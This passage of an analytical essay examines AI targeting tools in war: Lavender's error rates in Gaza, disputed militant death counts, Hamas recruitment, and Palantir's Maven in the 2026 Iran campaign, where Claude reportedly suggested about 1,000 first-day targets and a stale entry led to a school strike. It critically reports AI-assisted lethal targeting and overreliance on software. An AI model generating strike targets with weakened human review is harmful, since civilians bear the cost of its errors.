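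CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, many from campaigns in which lawyers and policy staff reviewed every strike. Some of the deaths followed from a deliberate decision that the target justified the harm to civilians. The vast majority came from human error, when decision-makers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants.

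Neither finding is an error rate. Both come from studying what went wrong in incidents where civilians were harmed, so they leave out the occasions when soldiers identified someone correctly. An army that misidentifies one person in 500 and an army that misidentifies one in five could both find that misidentification caused half of their civilian casualties.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, report that roughly 14 to 17 percent of the people killed in American drone strikes in Pakistan were civilians. That figure is not comparable to Lavender's 10 percent, which is the share of marked people who were not militants. If the air force bombed 100 houses like the one officer A. described, with one suspect and ten civilians in each, and killed everyone inside, 1,100 people would die. If Lavender were right about 90 percent of the suspects, 90 of the dead would be militants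 and about 92 percent would be civilians. Most strikes will have been less deadly than that, but the list's accuracy is still a very poor guide to the share of civilians among the dead.

The Pakistan strikes are more useful for showing how much human performance can vary. Early on, the United States was willing to kill people because their behaviour looked suspicious, such as young men doing jumping jacks at what seemed to be a training camp. Like Lavender, these "signature strikes" picked people out by how closely they matched a pattern. From about 2011, the Obama administration began to require near certainty that the target was correctly identified and that no civilians would die. Raman and colleagues compared strikes before and after the change and estimate that it prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two casualties per strike. The exact numbers are uncertain because their data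 come from news reports and official statements, where dead civilians can easily be labelled militants. But the large fall in civilian deaths after the approval standard changed suggests that there is no single human error rate to compare Lavender with.

A fair comparison would give the same several hundred files to analysts who could not see Lavender's ratings, and have a separate team judge both the analysts' answers and Lavender's. It would also need to follow the procedure the army would have used without Lavender. Before the war, staff marked a few dozen people as senior operatives after long investigation. Even if they had been wrong about every one, they would have marked fewer innocent people than Lavender did at 90 percent accuracy.

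Bo (2025) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people, and says the comparison behind it is flawed. Klonowska and Woodcock, in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation*, question whether comparing people with AI helps to decide if an attack is lawful. They have a point, because an attacker must take the precautions feasible for him, and it is no defence that somebody else would have done worse. But even if the comparison cannot settle the legal question, an army choosing between two ways of finding targets needs to know which one kills fewer people by mistake.

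### Living with the margin of error

The officer who defended short checks on junior suspects said that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error" and "to live with it". A reasonable argument for this is that junior militants do most of the fighting, and an army that waits for certainty about each of them will lose soldiers to men it could have killed earlier. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a commentary on American military rules, objects to using courtroom standards of proof such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". It argues that soldiers often have to decide quickly under combat stress, and that such standards would shift responsibility from commanders to lawyers.

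That argument is less persuasive for strikes on men at home, which are seldom urgent. The same commentary accepts that rules of engagement can easily require specific types of sources to confirm a target, and says soldiers find such rules straightforward. Israel had such a rule before the war and relaxed it.

Proportionality is also a problem for the argument about junior targets, because killing a low-ranking militant brings a small military advantage and so can justify only a small risk to civilians. The officers describe an army that accepted more risk of error for these men because they mattered less. That makes sense as a way to ration analysts' time, but morally it is the reverse of what proportionality requires. In the 100 houses above, a list that is 90 percent accurate leads to ten strikes that kill 110 people for no military advantage. With a batch that was 60 percent accurate,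 there would be 40 such strikes and 440 such deaths.

Critics also object to treating mistakes "statistically", as one officer put it, because an accuracy figure for the whole list doesn't show how strong the evidence is against a particular man. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the evidence, including the quality of the sources, data and methods. The officer could reply that all intelligence is uncertain, and that an informant who is right nine times in ten is no better than software with the same record. That defence depends on Lavender having that record for the men he was approving. The test covered only one list on one day, and if B. is right that officers lowered the threshold when they ran out of targets, nobody had measured the error rate for the men they added.

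## Whether counting targets measured progress in the war

Israel's military regularly announced how many targets it had struck in Gaza and how many militants it believed it had killed. Even if every target had been correct, those totals would not have shown whether Israel was winning, because Hamas could recruit men to replace the dead. American commanders, who had no targeting software, had much the same problem when they counted bodies in Vietnam.

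### The body count in Vietnam

Commanders in Vietnam had no stable front line to follow, so they used the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. A notorious example is Operation Speedy Express, which the US Army's 9th Infantry Division fought under Major General Julian Ewell in the northern Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, a US government page, puts enemy casualties at nearly 11,000 and American dead at about 270, but captured weapons at fewer than 750. Wikipedia's *Operation Speedy Express* gives the official count of enemy dead as 10,889, which is nearly 15 for each captured weapon.

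Civilians probably account for much of this gap. According to Wikipedia, an internal Defense Department report estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. That would leave about 3,900 to 5,900 fighters, or five to eight for each weapon. Some of the gap may also exist because helicopter crews and gunners killed people in places that no American soldier searched afterwards, and because some guerrillas carried supplies instead of rifles.

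Wikipedia quotes David Hackworth, who commanded a battalion in the operation, as saying that many innocent people died because of the drive by Ewell and his colleague Ira Hunt "to have the highest count in the land". Ewell and Hunt later wrote that the division's new methods had greatly increased its combat power. Its ratio of enemy to American dead rose from 24 to one in the first month to 134 to one in April 1969. But a division would also report a ratio that high if many of the people it killed were unarmed.

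Armies don't need AI to chase numbers. It is harder to show that Operation Speedy Express had poor results. The United States claimed success, while the Viet Cong said the operation had failed to stop their activities in the region, and neither side was neutral. The body count can't show which side was right, because it rose whether the division was killing guerrillas or farmers.

Ewell's division counted deaths among people it called the enemy, whereas the staff in Israel's targets division counted target files, which are proposals to attack. A body count is wrong when soldiers record a dead farmer as a guerrilla, but even an accurate count of targets gives a commander no information about Hamas, because it records what his own side did. In both wars, officers could raise the number by widening their definition of the enemy. American soldiers could do this when they reported the dead, and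 Israeli officers reportedly did it before the strike, when they decided how low a rating was enough to count someone as the enemy.

### 22,000 dead militants or 8,900

The Israeli military also reported killing more than 22,000 militants in Gaza, according to Naftemporiki's *IDF*, a Greek summary of a Times of Israel report published after the October 2025 ceasefire. The military's own intelligence records from May 2025 contained a much lower number.

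The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call revealed those records in August 2025. Abraham (2025), in *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, describes a classified database in which Israeli intelligence records the deaths of militants from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May it listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or "probably dead", according to the Guardian's text in the Irish Examiner's *Revealed*. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then. If everyone else was a civilian, then:

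civilian share = 1 − (8,900 ÷ 53,000) ≈ 83%

The military confirmed to +972 and Local Call that the database existed. When the Guardian asked, the military said it had decided to "rephrase" that response, according to Al Jazeera's *Did Israel know over 80 percent of those it killed in Gaza*. Its new statement disputed the figures but did not answer questions about the data.

The true civilian share of deaths could be higher or lower than 83 percent, though Abraham calls that figure a minimum and Arab News' *Gaza civilian death toll could be as high as 83%* treats it as a maximum. The share would be higher if some of the "probably dead" were alive, or if many civilians still lay uncounted under the rubble. It would be lower if Israel had killed fighters without learning that they were dead, which is quite likely, since the army reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior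 men. Arab News reports that the database held 47,653 names, far more than Israel's estimate of Hamas's whole armed wing. Israel therefore probably knew of most fighters, but it could still have missed some of their deaths.

Five more months of war do not explain the gap between 8,900 and 22,000. The health ministry's total rose by about 14,000 between May and 3 October 2025, and more than nine in ten of those people would have had to be militants to account for the difference. The public figure therefore probably includes thousands of people whom intelligence had not identified by name. Officers may have had decent reasons to think some of these people were fighters, but the military has not published those reasons. A retired Israeli general quoted in the investigation said there was "absolutely no connection" between the numbers officials announced and what was happening.

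Even the public figure implies that most of the dead were civilians. *The Human Toll of the Gaza War* (Crawford, 2025) gives the ministry's count on 3 October as 67,075 and says it is probably too low. If 22,000 of those people were militants, about 67 percent were civilians. Crawford uses the database and estimates roughly 80 percent, compared with 26 percent in the American-led war in Afghanistan and 4 percent in Ukraine. The Ukrainian figure is low mainly because two large armies are fighting each other, so it is a poor benchmark for a war in crowded cities. Afghanistan is a better one, though most of that war took place in the countryside.

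These percentages can't show how often Lavender was wrong, not least because they include deaths from shelling and ground fighting.

### How many fighters Hamas had left

If 22,000 militants died, Hamas should have been close to collapse. The same military assessments put its armed wing at about 30,000 before the war and about 20,000 after the ceasefire. Leaving aside men who were captured or too badly wounded to fight:

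recruits = fighters left − fighters before + fighters killed

If Israel killed 22,000 fighters, as it announced, Hamas must have recruited about 12,000 men during the war, more than half as many as it lost, but if the number killed was 8,900, it need not have recruited anyone. These estimates are rough because both death counts include Islamic Jihad and the lower one stops in May. The military says Hamas did recruit, which fits the higher count better, but nobody has published a reliable number of recruits.

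Most later estimates are higher. In April 2026, i24NEWS's *IDF estimates Hamas managed to rebuild military wing 'significantly'* (2026) reported that, according to an internal military document, Hamas had used the ceasefire to recruit. The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY ESTIMATE* gives figures from the security establishment published by Kan, Israel's public broadcaster. *Hamas is rebuilding its terror army, report says* (Isaacson, 2026) cites an estimate from Channel 12, and The Times of Israel's *Israel tells US Hamas doesn't plan to disarm* cites one from Haaretz. Israel National News' *80,000 operatives* (2026) cites the most recent estimate, from Ynet.

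| Date | Estimated strength | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 30,000 | Naftemporiki |
| Before the war | 35,000 | The Yeshiva World |
| After the October 2025 ceasefire | 20,000 | Naftemporiki |
| 2026 | 25,000 | The Yeshiva World |
| September 2026 | 25,000 to 30,000 | Isaacson |
| Autumn 2026 | 30,000 to 40,000 | The Times of Israel |
| November 2026 | 30,000 | Israel National News |

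Taken at face value, these figures mean that Hamas was about as large in late 2026 as before the war, after Israel had struck some 40,300 targets in the first year alone. But they may not all cover the same people, since some refer to fighters and others to "operatives", a looser word that could include policemen.

Almost all of these estimates also come from Israeli officials, whose incentives changed. During the war, the military had reason to stress how many militants it had killed. By autumn 2026, the Trump administration was pressing Israel to carry out its peace plan, and the military was telling American officers that only military operations could disarm Hamas. A high estimate of Hamas's strength helped that argument. The lower estimates are probably safer to rely on, though even 25,000 would mean that Hamas had grown since the ceasefire.

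### Damage that a headcount misses

Counting Hamas's men can also understate what Israel achieved. The military says it systematically broke up most of Hamas's five brigades and 24 battalions, though some units in central Gaza remained largely intact. According to Kan, the elite Nukhba force fell from about 5,000 to 2,500. An experienced company commander is much harder to replace than a foot soldier, and the military considers the recruits much lower in quality.

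Hamas also has trouble training recruits. According to Gândul's *Paradoxul din Gaza*, a Romanian summary of an analysis in The Insider, they receive only theoretical instruction because Israel would immediately bomb an exercise in the open. Hamas is down to a few hundred rockets and can't pay its fighters in full. In *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?*, Eichner and Ben Kimon (October 2026) reported that Israeli officials thought Hamas could raid bases or abduct soldiers but was too weak to repeat the 7 October attack on the same scale. If the army's main goal was to prevent another such attack, it could reasonably count this weakness as a success.

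It is less clear how much of this success came from bombing a long list of targets. The military estimated that Israel had destroyed only a quarter of Hamas's tunnels by the ceasefire, although that included the vast majority of the attack tunnels and command centres it had focused on. Haaretz's sources said Hamas still had weapons stockpiled in areas that Israeli ground troops had stayed out of, partly out of fear for hostages there. Isaacson also reports that Hamas was making rockets in places the army had not entered. This suggests ground operations achieved something air strikes could not, though the army may also have bombed those areas less because of the hostages.

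Officer B. thought the killing would help Hamas recruit. The evidence is mixed. Gândul reported that a Palestinian polling institute found support for Hamas in Gaza and the West Bank fell from 35 percent in late 2025 to 19 percent in October 2026, so the bombing has not brought Hamas lasting popularity. But an armed group can find thousands of recruits in a population of two million even if most people dislike it, especially if it still pays wages and few other employers do.

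### Who governs Gaza

Israel's declared aim was to eradicate Hamas, which depends on more than how many fighters and rockets Hamas has. In November 2026, La Notizia's *Hamas ricostruisce il suo potere a Gaza* reported Israeli intelligence estimates that 22 of the 25 prewar municipalities were working again, along with all 17 ministries and about 50,000 civilian officials. Hamas was also collecting taxes, in some cases on business merchants had done during the war.

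Hamas agreed on paper to give up government. It announced on 6 July 2026 that it was dissolving its administration, and on 30 July it accepted a plan to transfer power to a US-backed committee of Palestinian technocrats. By 19 November the committee had still not entered Gaza. Gândul reports that Israel refused to let the committee's members in, or to let 16,500 new Palestinian policemen train in Egypt, because it feared that Hamas would control the new administration from behind the scenes. That fear may be reasonable, but Hamas remained in charge partly because of an Israeli political decision, which no number of air strikes could have changed.

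Both sides can claim to have won. In October 2026, *Hamas claims victory despite Israel's control of 70% of Gaza Strip* (Weiss, 2026) described an Israeli intelligence assessment that Hamas considered itself the victor because it had survived three years of fighting without surrendering. Israel held most of the territory and had killed many of the people who planned the October 7 attack. But most of Gaza's population lived in the part that Hamas still ran, so Israel had not achieved its main political aim.

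The totals the military announced were a poor guide to progress because they kept rising whatever happened to Hamas's ability to fight, recruit or govern. This does not prove that a shorter target list would have worked better, since Hamas might have kept more of its commanders and rockets.

### What Maven is supposed to do

The United States, which has its own targeting software, offers the clearest evidence of whether this problem is limited to Israel. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from more than 150 sources on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and the software suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike them. A user can then order the attack from the same screen.

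*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the problems Maven is meant to solve. Drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, the data sat in systems that did not work together, and staff had to move information by hand from the people who found targets to those who chose weapons. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, each analyst could study a target for about 30 times as long, or handle about 30 times as many targets.

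Most of the figures supporters cite are about handling more targets with fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but gives no error rates to support this.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, goes much further. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, he claimed that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in the 2026 war with Iran. That would make the work 650 to 1,300 times more efficient and leave less than five minutes per site. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so his claim is better evidence of what Palantir thinks the Pentagon wants to hear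 than of how the targeting was done.

Rudaw also cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day after Palantir added large language models, up from fewer than 100 before it had AI. Reviewing 5,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20 people working the same hours would have less than two minutes per target. Careful review is compatible with either the staffing goal or the speed goal alone, but meeting both would leave hardly any time for it.

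### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, the White House was reporting more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That is about 340 a day, fewer than the roughly 430 a day that Israel reported in Gaza at the start of its war. Many of the Iranian targets were also of a different kind, including command posts, air defences and factories. An officer can use satellite pictures to check a factory, but not to check whether a man belongs to Hamas.

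The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said in March that it was unclear how the military used Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that month that his staff used AI tools to sift data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

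One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong, based on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

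The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US target database still listed it as part of the base. Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings the next year. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

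The Trump administration then demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff loaded the old entry into Maven with the rest. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

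The military had also weakened a check that might have helped. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. American doctrine also has an optional step for testing the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Centcom used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying profession in the American military, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

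### How much Maven had to do with it

Officials disagree about whether to blame AI. In March, some told the New York Times that the mistake was human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same view from its own sources. It points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. The wrong entry was certainly older than Maven's role in the war, and a team working by hand from the same database could have bombed the same school.

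But that team could not have prepared 1,000 targets so quickly, and might have had to spend longer on each one. Officials in the later account blame a combination of old data, haste, missing staff and too much trust in the software. This explanation seems the most convincing, although the Pentagon has not released the report that would confirm it. United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

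Nobody can calculate an error rate for the campaign from one school, because the military has not published how many of its other targets were wrong. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, a press report translated by the Argentine defence university UNDEF, says that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures measure recognition of things in images, such as a truck or a launcher, whereas the mistake in Minab was about who used a clearly visible building.

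As in the officers' account of Gaza, leaders in the Iran war demanded a large number of strikes at once, software supplied the targets, and commanders had reduced the human checks. But there is no sign that anyone rewarded American staff for the number of targets they produced or lowered a threshold to fill a quota. The demand in Iran seems to have come as an order to hit hard on the first day, and it shortened the time for review. The White House still described the campaign afterwards by the number of targets, and claimed that all of them were legitimate.

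Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person said the function had already caught some anomalies.
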